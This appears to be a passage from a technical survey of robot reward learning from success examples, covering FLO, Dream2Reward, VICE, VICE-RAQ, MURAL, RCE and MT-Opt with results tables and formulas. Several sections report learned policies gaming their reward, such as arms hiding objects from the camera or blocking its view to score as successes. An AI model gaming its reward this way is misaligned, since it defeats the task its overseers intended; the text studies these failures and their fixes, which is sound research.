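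Xie and colleagues tested 30 new shapes. They lined up the centres of the final and desired strings and measured the average distance between matching pearls. An "oracle" that used this true distance as its reward shows roughly the best achievable result.

| Reward | Median distance | Middle half of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder distance | 0.59 | 0.50 to 0.69 |
| Pixel distance | 0.54 | 0.34 to 0.70 |
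| FLO | 0.27 | 0.18 to 0.34 |
| Oracle | 0.16 | 0.13 to 0.23 |

FLO halved the error of pixel distance, but the ranking depends on the details of the test. In Finn's earlier version, with 10 test shapes and a different learning algorithm, pixel distance did better than FLO, with an error of 0.23 against 0.37. According to the thesis, simulated images suit a pixel-by-pixel comparison because they are clean and have a fixed background. Its description of the training images doesn't mention random colours. Changing the rope's colour alters every pixel of the rope but not its shape, so the random colours in the later version probably account for part of the reversal.

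In most of the tasks where the rope ended up in a poor shape, the learning algorithm had still raised the reward. Xie and colleagues conclude that the policy was exploiting errors in the classifier. The threshold didn't prevent this because it filters out only the errors that the classifier makes with low confidence.

The classifier is likely to make confident mistakes because of how its training images were chosen. The images show successes from other tasks and the results of random movements, but not the shapes a policy reaches when it maximises this classifier's output. Xie and colleagues propose finding such shapes during training and adding them as new examples of failure, as VICE, a method from the same year, already did.

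### Walking up to an object

The third experiment took place in VizDoom, a simulated first-person 3D world. The agent had to walk up to a particular one of five objects in a room. In the training data, successes were views of the object from 70 to 90 distance units away, and failures were views from 100 to 200 units away, so the classifier had to judge distance as well as recognise the object. The failures also included successes from other tasks and views of walls and corners.

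The agent could go forward, turn left, turn right or do nothing, and had 30 steps per attempt. A person judged the results because Xie and colleagues found it difficult to write a success test for this task too. With FLO, the agent reached the object in 77.8% of 45 trials, compared with 44.0% with autoencoder distance and 33.0% with pixel distance.

This is a weaker test of new goals than the real-arm experiment. VizDoom has few objects, so the target objects had already appeared in training, and only their combinations and positions were new. In addition, a trial counted as a success if the target appeared in the lower third of the agent's view at any point, even if the agent then walked on.

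### What the five pictures cost

The five pictures work only because of a much larger shared collection, and each of the three experiments needed its own:

| Experiment | Earlier tasks | Different images | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging objects | 122 | 5,490 | people |
| Shaping a rope | 360 | 11,800 | simulator |
| Walking to an object | 100 | 10,200 | simulator |

The simulated images took little human effort, since a program generated and labelled them. For the real arm, people had to arrange and photograph objects thousands of times. In the earlier formula, total = S + N × c, the shared work S is 5,490 images and the additional work c for each new goal is five images.

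Whether this is a good exchange depends on the alternative. *PAKT* needed roughly 4,500 images per task, so FLO's shared collection would save images overall by the second task. If each new task instead needed only the 70 or so labelled examples that each of FLO's own training tasks had, the saving would take about 85 tasks to appear. A network trained from scratch on 70 images would hardly be reliable, though, so the true number of tasks is probably much lower. The comparison with *PAKT* also favours FLO, because a memory module one millimetre out of place is a failure, but FLO's standard of "more than half" would have accepted it.

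The 5,490 images also cover only the position of one object relative to another, so a user who wants a drawer closed or a towel folded would need a classifier trained on other tasks. This limit matters in practice. *PAKT*, for example, trained a separate classifier for each of four assembly tasks because success looked too different from one to the next. Finn says more generally that meta-learning shifts the burden from designing algorithms to designing tasks.

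To photograph five successes, somebody has to arrange the scene five times. Ebert and colleagues also tested a method in which the user clicks on a point on the object and then on the place where it should go. This takes less effort, allows more precise placement and copes well with clutter. But it can't express goals like "in front of the plate, wherever the plate is", and for those they recommend the classifier.

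### Successes without any failures in 2026

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, places learning from examples of success among the approaches that predate large pretrained models. Newer reward models usually cover many tasks and take the goal as a sentence. The survey also states that a model that judges success can reject only the kinds of failure its negative examples cover, which is the limit FLO's rope policies ran into. Such a model fails to reject a wrong object or a wrong destination unless its training included such cases or it connects the scene to the instruction.

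*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) uses no negative examples at any stage. It trains a reward model only on recordings of successful manipulation, some by robots and some by people wearing cameras. FLO needed no failures of the new task, but it did need thousands from earlier tasks.

It manages this by judging movements instead of finished scenes. A pretrained network compresses each camera image into a list of numbers. From the last few images and the instruction, a second network predicts how this list would change over the next half second if the task were going well. The system then compares the predicted change v with the actual change u. With the settings in the paper, the calculation comes down to

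m = the smaller of ‖u‖/‖v‖ and ‖v‖/‖u‖

reward = m · cos(u, v) − 0.3 · (1 − m)

where ‖u‖ is the size of a change and cos(u, v) is 1 when the two changes point the same way and −1 when they are opposite. The system also limits the result to between −1 and 1.

| In the last half second | cos(u, v) | m | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The scene changed as predicted | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It changed the right way, but half or twice as much | 1 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
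| Almost nothing changed | any | near 0 | about −0.3 |
| It changed the opposite way | −1 | 1 | −1 |

If a gripper loses its object near the goal, the image may still look like a late stage of the task, so a model that scores progress may keep rewarding the robot. Dream2Reward's score falls as soon as the scene stops changing as predicted, and it can rise again if the robot recovers.

Zhang and colleagues tested the score on 400 recordings from a real robot. Dream2Reward gave a randomly chosen success a higher average score than a randomly chosen failure about 95% of the time. Of two other general reward models, Robometer did so 93% of the time and Robo-Dopamine 41%, which is worse than guessing. Without the instruction, Dream2Reward's figure fell to 80%. However, 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a robot policy, so a model could separate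 many of them just by how smoothly the arm moved.

A test of exploitation avoids this problem, because the policy learns from the reward and a simulator checks the outcome. In a simulated task of closing a microwave, Zhang and colleagues saved versions of the policy at intervals during training and selected the 20% with the highest learned reward. The selected versions succeeded in every attempt when trained with Dream2Reward, but in only 0.5% of attempts when trained with Robo-Dopamine, despite their high learned rewards. In the only other task, closing a drawer, Dream2Reward also led to near-complete success and Robo-Dopamine did not.

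On a real robot, the team used each reward model to label 100 recordings for each of four tasks, such as putting a cucumber on a plate or opening a bag and inserting a package. Another network learned from these labels which actions were promising and steered an existing policy towards them. The policy succeeded in 17% of 200 trials without this guidance, 22.5% with Robo-Dopamine, 28% with Robometer and 34.5% with Dream2Reward. Dream2Reward's improvement over the unguided policy is too large to be chance. Its 13-trial lead over Robometer could be chance, although Dream2Reward came first in all four tasks.

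With Dream2Reward, the user describes a new goal in one sentence instead of providing five pictures. But unlike FLO's classifier, Dream2Reward does not directly indicate whether the task is done. It also makes only one prediction for each moment, so if there are two good ways to reach a cup and the robot takes the one the model did not predict, the reward may be low. FLO's classifier would not have this problem, because it scores only the finished scene, however the robot got there.

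## Correcting the classifier during training: VICE and active queries

Xie and colleagues trained their classifier before the policy started to learn, then froze it. A frozen classifier can't learn from the false positives the policy finds, so the policy can keep exploiting them.

### Why a frozen classifier fails

Suppose someone trains a classifier for the mug task on photographs of successes and on images of an arm moving at random. The scores in this table are invented:

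| What the camera shows | Task done? | Frozen classifier | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mug far from the coaster | no | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Mug touching the edge of the coaster | no | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Mug on the coaster | yes | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Gripper blocking the view of the coaster | no | 0.97 | 0.04 |

The arm almost never blocked the view while it moved at random, so the failures contained no image like the last one, and the classifier's score for that image is little more than a guess. The policy will learn to block the view, because doing so earns more reward than finishing the task. The last column shows the scores after someone has added images of the blocked view to the failures and retrained the classifier.

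The false positive can earn more total reward than a real success, even with a lower score, if the arm reaches it sooner. Suppose blocking the view scores only 0.80, the reward is the logarithm of the score, and an attempt lasts 50 steps. The arm needs 5 steps to block the view and 30 to push the mug onto the coaster, and every step before either outcome scores 0.02. The total reward is then about −30 for blocking the view and about −119 for finishing the task.

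Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, observed this behaviour in simulated arms that learned from a frozen reward model. One arm, which had to lift a toy banana, dropped it but still received a high reward because the gripper was outside the camera's view. Another had to stack two cubes and instead hid all the objects from the camera. Xu and Denil also trained several reward models and used the lowest prediction. On a simulated walking task, this helped at first, but the policy later got worse because it had reached states where none of the models was reliable.

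### Rewards as probabilities of an event

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a method called VICE that keeps training the classifier while the policy learns. It starts from a different reading of what a reward is. Let e be 1 if some event, such as the mug being on the coaster, happens at a given step, and 0 otherwise. The reward for taking action a in state s is then

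r(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a)

This is the logarithmic reward described earlier, which reaches its maximum of 0 when the event is certain. Any other reward with an upper limit fits this form once its designer subtracts a constant to make its maximum 0. The robot never has to observe the event, which is useful when nothing in the room can detect that the task is done.

The user can choose between three goals, which Fu and colleagues call queries:

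- **ALL:** the event should happen at every step, as when a robot has to keep its balance.
- **AT:** the event should happen at one particular step, such as the end of the attempt.
- **ANY:** the event should happen at least once, no matter when.

Adding up log-probabilities is the same as multiplying the probabilities, so ordinary reinforcement learning with this reward corresponds to ALL. ANY needs a different rule for working backwards from later steps to earlier ones:

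Q = log(p + (1 − p) · e^V)

Here p is the probability that the event happens now, and e^V (the exponential of V, unrelated to the event e) is the probability that it happens at some later step. If the next state is uncertain, the rule averages e^V over the possible next states. Q is the logarithm of the probability that the event happens now or later.

Suppose a plan has two steps, and the event has probability 0.3 at the first and 0.5 at the second. The probability that it happens at least once (ANY) is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65, so Q = log 0.65 = −0.43. The probability that it happens both times (ALL) is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, and its logarithm is −1.90. A second plan with probabilities of 0.05 and 0.9 gives 0.905 for at least once and 0.045 for both times, so it scores higher than the first plan under ANY but lower under ALL. For putting a mug on a coaster, ANY is closer to what most people mean,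 since a slow start doesn't matter.

Fu and colleagues compared ANY and ALL using event probabilities they wrote by hand. When a simulated arm had to throw a block at a target, the average distance from the target was about the same under both, but the closest approach was 0.25 under ANY and 0.36 under ALL. This is weak evidence, because there were only five trials and the spread was about 0.2. The figures for a simulated running robot are hard to interpret, because its reported minimum distance under ALL (2.01) is larger than its reported average (1.33).

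### Training the classifier against the policy

Usually nobody can write down the event probabilities, so VICE learns them from examples of success. The user supplies no failures, because these come from the policy. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy and record its states and actions.
2. Train the classifier to distinguish the user's successes from these records.
3. Improve the policy using the new reward.

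If the policy learns to block the camera, images of the blocked view enter the failures in the next round and their score falls. The policy then has to look elsewhere for reward. A classifier trained to separate two sources of data in this way is called a discriminator, and in VICE it has a particular form:

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a | s))

D is the estimated probability that a state and action came from the user's successes and not from the policy. The neural network computes f, and π(a | s) is the probability with which the current policy chooses action a in state s. (For continuous movements it is a probability density.)

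The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π. The term f is the learned reward. The term −log π gives the policy more reward for unlikely actions, which keeps its behaviour varied. This is known as maximum-entropy reinforcement learning.

The formula also keeps the learned reward informative at the end of training. Once the policy's behaviour matches the successes, no classifier can separate them, so the best possible output is 0.5 everywhere, and an ordinary classifier could no longer identify which states are successes. In VICE, D = 0.5 only means that exp f = π, so f can still vary across states and actions. In theory, f at this point equals log p(e = 1 | s, a), which is the reward the method is meant to learn.

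The derivation is approximate. Fu and colleagues acknowledge that it ignores changes in which states the policy visits, so the failures they use are a biased sample.

### VICE in simulation

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks. A small object had to find its way through a maze, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a point three metres away, and an arm had to push a cylinder to a target. The maze and the arm used camera images. The frozen classifier in the comparison learned from the same kind of successes and from states that a random policy had reached. Another learner received the true sparse reward, 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside. The table shows the average final distance from the goal over five runs, using the ALL query:

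| Task | Success examples | Frozen classifier | VICE | True sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | 1,000 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Ant | 500 | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Pushing | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |

With the frozen classifier, the ant ended almost as far from the goal as it had started. Under the ANY query it ended even further away, at 3.93. VICE gave similar results under both queries. The maze results vary too much between runs to show a clear advantage for VICE over the frozen classifier, but the differences on the two harder tasks are large.

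On those two tasks, VICE also did better than the true sparse reward, although it had less information. Fu and colleagues attribute this to the shaping from its learned probabilities. On the pushing task, VICE did about as well as a hand-written shaped reward based on the exact positions of the arm and the cylinder.

The pushing task needed 10,000 images of success, more than twice as many labelled images as *PAKT* used for one task. It also needed 1,000 rounds of training with 10,000 samples each. Ten million samples are practical to collect in a simulator, but not on a single real arm.

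### Making VICE practical for a real arm

Singh and colleagues reduced both burdens in a method called VICE-RAQ, where RAQ stands for reinforcement learning with active queries. For each active query, the algorithm selects an image and a person says whether it shows a success.

The largest saving in robot time comes from reusing old experience. The original VICE is on-policy, so each update uses only data from the current policy. VICE-RAQ uses soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that stores all past experience and learns from it repeatedly. The examples of failure used to train the classifier also come from this stored experience.

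The discriminator's formula requires an action for every example, but a photograph of a mug on a coaster doesn't include one. VICE-RAQ supplies one by running the current policy on the photograph and sampling an action from its output. As the policy approaches the behaviour that leads to success, these actions should approach the right ones.

Singh and colleagues also smoothed the classifier. Neural networks often switch abruptly from "failure" to "success", which makes the reward almost sparse. A technique called mixup blends pairs of training images and their labels:

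new image = λ · image₁ + (1 − λ) · image₂

new label = λ · label₁ + (1 − λ) · label₂

With λ = 0.7, a success blended with a failure gets the label 0.7. This teaches the network to change its output gradually. In simulation, mixup helped a great deal with opening a door and picking up a ball, but slightly reduced performance on pushing a mug.

### Which image to ask about

At fixed intervals, VICE-RAQ shows a person the image with the highest predicted probability of success from the robot's experience since the last question. A common alternative in machine learning is to ask about the most uncertain image, whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5. In the invented table, that would be the mug touching the edge of the coaster (0.45). The answer would make the boundary between success and failure more precise, but the robot would keep blocking the camera. VICE-RAQ would ask about the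 blocked view immediately because it has the highest score.

Singh and colleagues found that the uncertainty rule didn't work very well. Their explanation is that a reward doesn't need to be accurate everywhere, but it must not contain false positives that the policy can reach, and these are found among the high scores. Successes are also rare early in training, and asking about high-scoring images is more likely to find them.

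The first part of this argument applies mainly to RAQ without VICE, where a "no" adds a new failure to the training data. In the combined method, VICE-RAQ, a "no" changes nothing because every state the policy visits already counts as a failure, but a "yes" adds the image to the successes. The questions therefore mostly provide more examples of success, including ones that look different from the user's photographs.

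### Results on a real arm

Singh and colleagues trained a Sawyer arm on three tasks directly from camera images, with 80 photographs of success for each:

| | Pushing a mug onto a coaster | Draping a cloth over a box | Placing a book on a shelf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to a person | 25 | 50 | 75 |
| Robot time | about 1.5 hours | about 4 hours | about 3 hours |
| Frozen classifier | 0% | 0% | 0% |
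| Queries only (RAQ) | 60% | 100% | 0% |
| VICE only (off-policy) | 0% | 100% | 60% |
| VICE-RAQ | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Each percentage comes from ten trials. The frozen classifier's failure on all three tasks is convincing. The 100% figures are less precise, since a robot with a 75% success rate would still succeed ten times in a row about 6% of the time. The trials also appear to test one trained policy per method and task. In simulation, VICE and RAQ varied considerably between training runs, so some of their results on the real arm might have differed in another run.

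In simulation, each method was run five times, starting from only ten success images. VICE-RAQ opened a cabinet door almost every time by the end of training, while VICE and RAQ each failed in some runs. The frozen classifier and the true sparse reward failed in nearly every run. On the simulated mug task, off-policy VICE did as well as VICE-RAQ, which suggests that its 0% success rate on the real mug task was not inevitable.

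A single goal image is not enough for the bookshelf task. The photographs of success showed books in different slots, and after training the arm usually put the book into the slot nearest to its starting position, because that earned the reward soonest. Singh and colleagues argue that a policy trained on a goal image would always aim for the slot in that image, even when the arm started on the other side of the shelf, but they did not train one for comparison.

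### What the answers cost

For the book task, a person provided 80 photographs and 75 answers, far fewer than the roughly 4,500 labelled images per task in *PAKT*. The answers covered less than 0.5% of the states the robot visited. But someone had to be available throughout training to answer a question every two to five minutes.

Unlike the few-shot method of Xie and colleagues, VICE-RAQ needs no collection of earlier tasks, so the shared work S is close to zero. The work for each task, c, is higher and does not fall as the robot learns more tasks. At the same rates, 100 tasks would take 8,000 photographs and 150 to 400 hours of robot time. Singh and colleagues name this lack of sharing between tasks as a limitation.

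They also compare their questions with those in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), the system behind the earlier figure of about a thousand comparisons. In it, people watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one. A neural network then learned a reward r̂ that explained their choices:

P(clip 1 preferred) = exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) / (exp(Σ r̂ over clip 1) + exp(Σ r̂ over clip 2))

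Christiano and colleagues report results on simulated robot tasks with 700 human comparisons, which take 35 to 58 minutes at three to five seconds each. VICE-RAQ needed 25 to 75 answers, or 105 to 155 human inputs counting the photographs. The gap in robot experience is larger. The preference system used tens of millions of steps, while VICE-RAQ used 6,200 to 25,000.

The comparison isn't entirely fair. Christiano and colleagues used an on-policy algorithm, which explains part of the difference in steps. Their system also started without examples, and it could learn behaviour such as a backflip, which a photograph of a finished scene can't define. The two projects agree on the main point, since Christiano and colleagues found that collecting answers throughout training prevented the policy from exploiting the learned reward. They also found that choosing clips on which several reward models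 disagreed made performance worse in some tasks, which fits the poor results of the uncertainty rule in VICE-RAQ.

### When the policy's successes count as failures

VICE labels everything the policy does as a failure. These labels are nearly all correct at the start, but as the policy improves, more of the "failures" show a mug standing on the coaster. The classifier is then trained to give low scores to images that look just like the user's photographs. It can reduce its error only by using irrelevant differences, such as the lighting in the photographs.

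Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, measured the effect in a closely related method that learns from complete demonstrations. Their agent followed written instructions in a simple grid world. They first trained the discriminator in the usual way, then removed the agent's successful attempts from the failures. The agent itself received no additional reward. These are the success rates with the smallest set of demonstrations:

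| Task | Usual method | Successes removed from the failures | Wrong instructions as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to an object | 52.3% | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Pick up an object in a given place | 60.4% | 98.2% | 96.5% |
| Put one object next to another | 26.9% | 66.7% | 98.2% |

The usual method reached 95% to 99% with 64 times as many demonstrations, so the problem is worst when examples are scarce. This matters for VICE-RAQ, which starts with 80 photographs, although these results come from a grid world with full demonstrations, a rather different setting.

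Removing the successes helps identify the problem but isn't a practical fix, because it requires knowing which attempts succeeded. The last column shows a remedy that doesn't require this knowledge. Żołna and colleagues paired each of the agent's attempts with a randomly chosen wrong instruction. An attempt that succeeded at "go to the yellow key", for example, almost certainly failed at "go to the red ball". They trained a second discriminator to recognise whether an attempt was finished. The remedy needs several tasks to draw instructions from, so it wouldn't work for a robot that is learning only to push a mug.

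Xu and Denil's solution works with a single task. They treat the policy's states as unlabelled, as an unknown mixture of successes and failures. Let η be the proportion of successes in the mixture, and let R be the average error from labelling a set of states as failures. Then

(1 − η) · R(failures) = R(policy's states) − η · R(successes)

The left side is the error the classifier should reduce, but there are no known failures to calculate it from. The right side uses only the policy's states and the known successes. It subtracts the part of the error that comes from unlabeled successes among those states.

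In a simulated lifting task, the usual discriminator kept accepting the demonstrations it had trained on but gradually began to reject successful demonstrations it had not seen. With the corrected error, it accepted both, and the policy learned faster and performed better. Researchers still have to choose η, which Xu and Denil kept fixed, at 0.5 in the lifting task, even though the true proportion rises as the policy improves.

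VICE-RAQ lessens the problem in a simpler way. Each "yes" adds one of the policy's successes to the positive examples, so lighting or camera position becomes a less reliable clue. But the same image also stays in the store that supplies the classifier's negative examples, so it can still be labeled both a success and a failure.

The contradiction disappears if every attempt has a reliable outcome label, because each new success can then become a positive example. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (Tsao, Wagenmaker and Levine, 2026) trains a discriminator to distinguish the policy's successful attempts from its unsuccessful ones. The discriminator scores each state and action by how typical it is of successful attempts, and this score is added to the sparse reward. The paper proves that, in environments without randomness, the best policy under the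 combined reward is also best under the sparse one. Training π0, a pretrained robot policy, took roughly half as long with the combined reward as with the sparse reward alone. The method needs one outcome label per attempt, whereas VICE-RAQ needs answers to only a few dozen queries.

### When nothing short of success scores

A classifier can also fail by being too strict. If it learns a sharp boundary around the user's successes, every other state scores close to zero and the policy has no indication of where to go. *MURAL* (Li, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) found that this happened with VICE on tasks that require exploration. Its comparison of the states each method visited showed that VICE had learned a misleading reward, which favoured closeness to the successes in x and y coordinates, and that the agent got stuck.

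MURAL asks how easily each state could be a success. In principle, it trains the classifier twice for every state, once with that state labelled as a success and once as a failure, and compares how well each label fits:

score = p₁ / (p₁ + p₀)

Here p₁ is the probability that the first classifier assigns to "success", and p₀ is the probability that the second assigns to "failure". In an unfamiliar region both labels fit, so the score is near 0.5. Retraining for every state would be too slow, so Li and colleagues approximate each retraining with a single step using MAML, the meta-learning technique used for few-shot goal inference.

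If the classifier treats all states as unrelated, the score becomes (G + 1) / (N + G + 2), where G is how often the state occurs among the success examples and N is how often the policy has visited it. A state with no examples and no visits scores 0.5. After eight visits its score falls to 0.1, so the policy moves on to states it has tried less often. The score of a state with five success examples also falls, from 0.86 before the first visit to 0.06 after 100, so the policy's own successes reduce its later scores. Li and colleagues limit this effect by training on equal numbers of success examples and policy states.

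MURAL learned faster than VICE in simulated mazes and in pushing, lifting and door-opening tasks. In all of these tests, MURAL received positions and other exact measurements, so the results don't show whether it works from camera images.

### Learning without a separate success classifier

VICE first learns which states are successes, and its reinforcement learning algorithm then estimates how much reward will follow from each action. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) introduced recursive classification of examples (RCE), which learns directly from success examples how likely an action is to lead to success later, without first learning a reward.

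RCE still trains a classifier, C(s, a), but this one is about the future. The ratio w = C / (1 − C) estimates the discounted probability of success from that point on. Training pushes C towards 1 for the success examples. For any other step in the robot's experience, the target depends on the ratio w at the next step:

target for C = γw / (1 + γw)

If γ = 0.9 and the next step has w = 0.5, the target is 0.45 / 1.45 = 0.31, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.45. Each step further from success reduces the ratio by a tenth, so information spreads backwards from the success examples to the actions that lead to them. The policy chooses actions with a high C.

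This largely avoids the contradiction in VICE. RCE compares actions that lead to success with all of the robot's experience. Its formula accounts for the successes in that experience, so it does not assume that every state the policy reaches is a failure.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested RCE on seven simulated manipulation tasks with 200 success examples each. It did better than VICE and several other methods on all seven, and only RCE made progress on hammering a nail and picking an object from a bin. With camera images, it learned to reach for objects of unfamiliar sizes and to clear an object off a table. Every method, including RCE, failed on harder image-based tasks.

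RCE's probabilities are also poorly calibrated (a prediction of 0.8 does not correspond to success in 80% of cases), so a robot could not safely use them to decide when to stop.

Success examples alone also don't show whether an outcome is common because it is better or because the person reaches it more easily. Suppose a person who tidies up usually puts things on a shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. The examples would contain many high shelves, and RCE would rate the high shelf as the better choice because it assumes that the person and the robot visit each state equally often. According to Eysenbach and colleagues, earlier methods, including VICE, make the same assumption implicitly.

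More recently, *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) applied the backward calculation to a robot's own attempts, using each attempt's outcome to estimate the probability of success at every earlier moment. The method learns from both good and bad attempts and needs no demonstrations. On real manipulation tasks, it raised success rates by 20% to 26%, and by 35% to 36% in conditions unlike those in training. Like the method of Tsao and colleagues, it depends on a correct judgment, at the end of each attempt, of whether it succeeded.

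## Success detectors for many tasks at once: MT-Opt

VICE-RAQ learns each task from scratch, so the photographs and answers used to teach an arm to shelve a book don't help it to push a mug. In *MT-Opt*, Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021) trained a single success classifier, which they call a success detector, to supply the rewards for 12 tasks on seven robot arms at Google. In eight of the tasks, the arm had to lift any object or a particular kind, such as a plastic carrot, sausage or can. In the other four, it had to put an object anywhere on a divided plate or in a given section of it.

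### Training the detector

At the end of each attempt, the detector receives images from three cameras and a label for the task. It estimates the probability that the task is done, and the system turns this into a reward of 1 or 0. All earlier steps get a reward of 0. The policy receives images from only one of the cameras. Kalashnikov and colleagues added the other two for the detector because even people often couldn't tell from a single image whether an attempt had succeeded. Judging only the final images rules out tasks that leave no visible trace, such as shaking a bottle.

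To add a new task, a user first spends about half an hour filming examples of success and failure, which takes no technical skill. For "place anywhere", the user moves objects around by hand and films two short videos, one with something always on the plate and one with the plate always empty. The failure videos include near misses, such as an object lying beside the plate. The user then changes the lighting, background and objects and films another pair.

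The pairing prevents the detector from learning differences unrelated to success. If someone filmed all the successes in the morning and all the failures in the afternoon, a network could tell them apart by the light, and if the user's hands appeared only in the successes, it could learn to look for hands. Within a pair, the light, hands and background are the same, so the outcome is the only consistent difference.

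These videos produced only a first version of the detector. Once the robots started practising, the lighting changed and they reached states that nobody had filmed. People therefore kept labelling images from the robots' attempts and retraining the detector, until they had labelled about 5,000 images per task, slightly more than *PAKT* used. At two seconds per image, the labelling would take nearly three hours per task. Some labels needed no human work, because a successful carrot lift is also a failure at lifting a banana and a success at lifting any object.

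The team tested the detector on images from one robot, all of which were held out of training. Depending on the task, it accepted 0% to 2% of failures and rejected 0% to 10% of successes. Even a low false positive rate matters when successes are rare. For the bottle task, the detector accepted 1% of failures and rejected 5% of successes, but only 7% of the labelled images showed a success. If attempts succeed at that rate, roughly one in eight of those the detector accepts is a failure.

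### Grading old attempts for other tasks

The policy learns by Q-learning. A network estimates Q(s, a, i), the discounted reward the robot can expect if it takes action a in state s while working on task i. Training moves this estimate towards

rᵢ + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′, i)

where s′ is the next state and rᵢ is the reward for task i. Since the only reward is a 1 at the end of a successful attempt, Q is roughly the probability of success, reduced a little for slow routes. The formula doesn't depend on what the robot was trying to do when it took the action. A stored attempt can therefore train the policy for any task, provided that something can supply the reward.

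If a robot tries to lift a carrot but lifts a sausage instead, the success detector can grade the same attempt as a failure at the carrot task and a success at the sausage task. Kalashnikov and colleagues call this task impersonation.

If every attempt were graded for all 12 tasks, each attempt to put something on a plate would also count as a failed attempt to lift a can. That label is correct, but the policy learns little about lifting cans from such examples, and they crowd out the useful failures. The team therefore divided the tasks by hand into lifting and placing, and shared attempts only within each group.

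MT-Opt also rebalances the training batches. The robots had collected 635,000 attempts at lifting any object, but only 4,000 to 6,000 at several other tasks. Rebalancing gives each task an equal share of every batch and keeps the ratio of successes to failures constant within each task.

To compare these choices, the team trained policies on the same stored data and gave each policy 100 attempts at every task on real robots:

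| Each attempt counts for | Batches | Mean success, 12 tasks | Mean, six tasks with least data | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| its own task only | as collected | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| its own task only | rebalanced | 55% | 42% | 16% |
| all 12 tasks | as collected | 21% | 13% | 7% |
| all 12 tasks | rebalanced | 35% | 21% | 2% |
| tasks in the same group | as collected | 46% | 32% | 17% |
| tasks in the same group | rebalanced | 58% | 50% | 29% |

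Sharing data across all tasks worked less well than sharing none. Most of the improvement came from rebalancing the data, which raised the mean success rate from 32% to 55% without any sharing. Sharing within groups of tasks then added only three points overall, which could be chance, but eight points on the tasks with the least data. Its effect varied widely by task. Success at placing an object in the bottom section of the plate rose from 57% to 87%, while success at placing one in the top left section fell from 75% to 53%.

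Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give another reason why sharing data between tasks can hurt performance. Algorithms that learn from stored data usually keep the policy close to the recorded actions, because their estimates for untried actions are unreliable. So adding poor attempts from other tasks keeps the policy close to poor actions too. In one simulation, a two-legged walker learned to jump from 5,000 steps of expert data. Adding more than 25 times as much mediocre running data cut its jumping score from 1,575 to 885.

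Yu and colleagues replaced the hand-made groups with an automatic rule. It shares a step with task i only if

Q̂(s, a, i) ≥ the k-th percentile of Q̂ over task i's own data

where Q̂ is a deliberately cautious estimate of Q and the researchers choose k. A step from another task thus has to look at least as promising as a certain fraction of the task's own steps. Across simulated walking, navigation and manipulation tasks, this did 17.5% better on average than the next best method.

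### Rare tasks and new ones

The full MT-Opt policy succeeded in 89% of attempts to lift any object, about the same as a policy trained for that task alone (88%). It did better than single-task policies on the rarer tasks. Policies trained separately on each task's own data succeeded in at most 4% of attempts to lift a banana, bottle, sausage, milk carton, box or can.

The robots tried to lift the sausage 5,400 times and succeeded 800 times. Their attempts to lift any object included another 11,200 successful sausage lifts. A policy trained on these 12,000 successes and the 4,600 failures succeeded in only 3% of attempts. The 12-task policy, trained on the same successes plus failures from other tasks, succeeded in 39%.

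Kalashnikov and colleagues credit much of this gain to the additional failures, many of which ended with the wrong object in the gripper. But in their experiments, a 12-task policy with rebalanced batches and no shared attempts also lifted the sausage 38% of the time, so most of the gain seems to come from training one network on many tasks with balanced batches. In support of this, when both used the same data, a policy trained on all 12 tasks did better at lifting and placing any object (89% and 85%) than one trained on only those two tasks (82% and 63%).

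Lifting a cloth and covering an object with it were harder tests, because the stored data contained no successes for either. The team trained the detector on the new tasks and used the existing lifting and placing policies to make the first attempts. After 11,000 attempts at lifting and 3,000 at covering, which took seven robots less than a day, the extended policy succeeded in 70% and 44% of attempts, compared with 33% and 5% without the old data. Another 16,000 attempts raised the extended policy's rates to 92% and 79%. Google's announcement, *Multi-Task Robotic Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Hausman and Chebotar, 2021), calls the 92% and 79% "zero-shot", meaning without training on the task, but they came after about 30,000 attempts at the two tasks.

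The additional work for a new task, c, is thus half an hour of filming, thousands of labels and a day or more of robot time. The shared work, S, is much larger. It included about 800,000 robot attempts over 16 months, which took 9,600 robot hours according to Hausman and Chebotar. So that the robots could work day and night, engineers built bins on a motorised hinge that tipped the objects back after each attempt. They also wrote simple programs to produce the first successes, one for picking (successful about 10% of the time) and one for placing (47%). The detector replaced the reward formula, but people still had to write these programs and group the tasks.

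### Drawing the reward over a video

Two years earlier, Cabi, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling data-driven robotics with reward sketching and batch reinforcement learning*, had also used a learned reward to reuse stored data. A person watches a video of an attempt and draws a curve from 0 to 1 showing how far the task has progressed at each moment, instead of labelling the outcome. Values in the top part of the scale mean the task is done. One person can annotate hundreds of frames a minute this way.

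Annotators agreed well on which moments of a video were better, but often used different parts of the scale. The reward model r therefore learns mainly from comparisons. If the curve places frame q more than 0.2 above frame t, the error is

max(0, r(t) − r(q) + 0.1)

which disappears once the model scores q at least 0.1 higher than t. A second term pushes the scores of completed frames above 0.9 and those of all others below 0.7.

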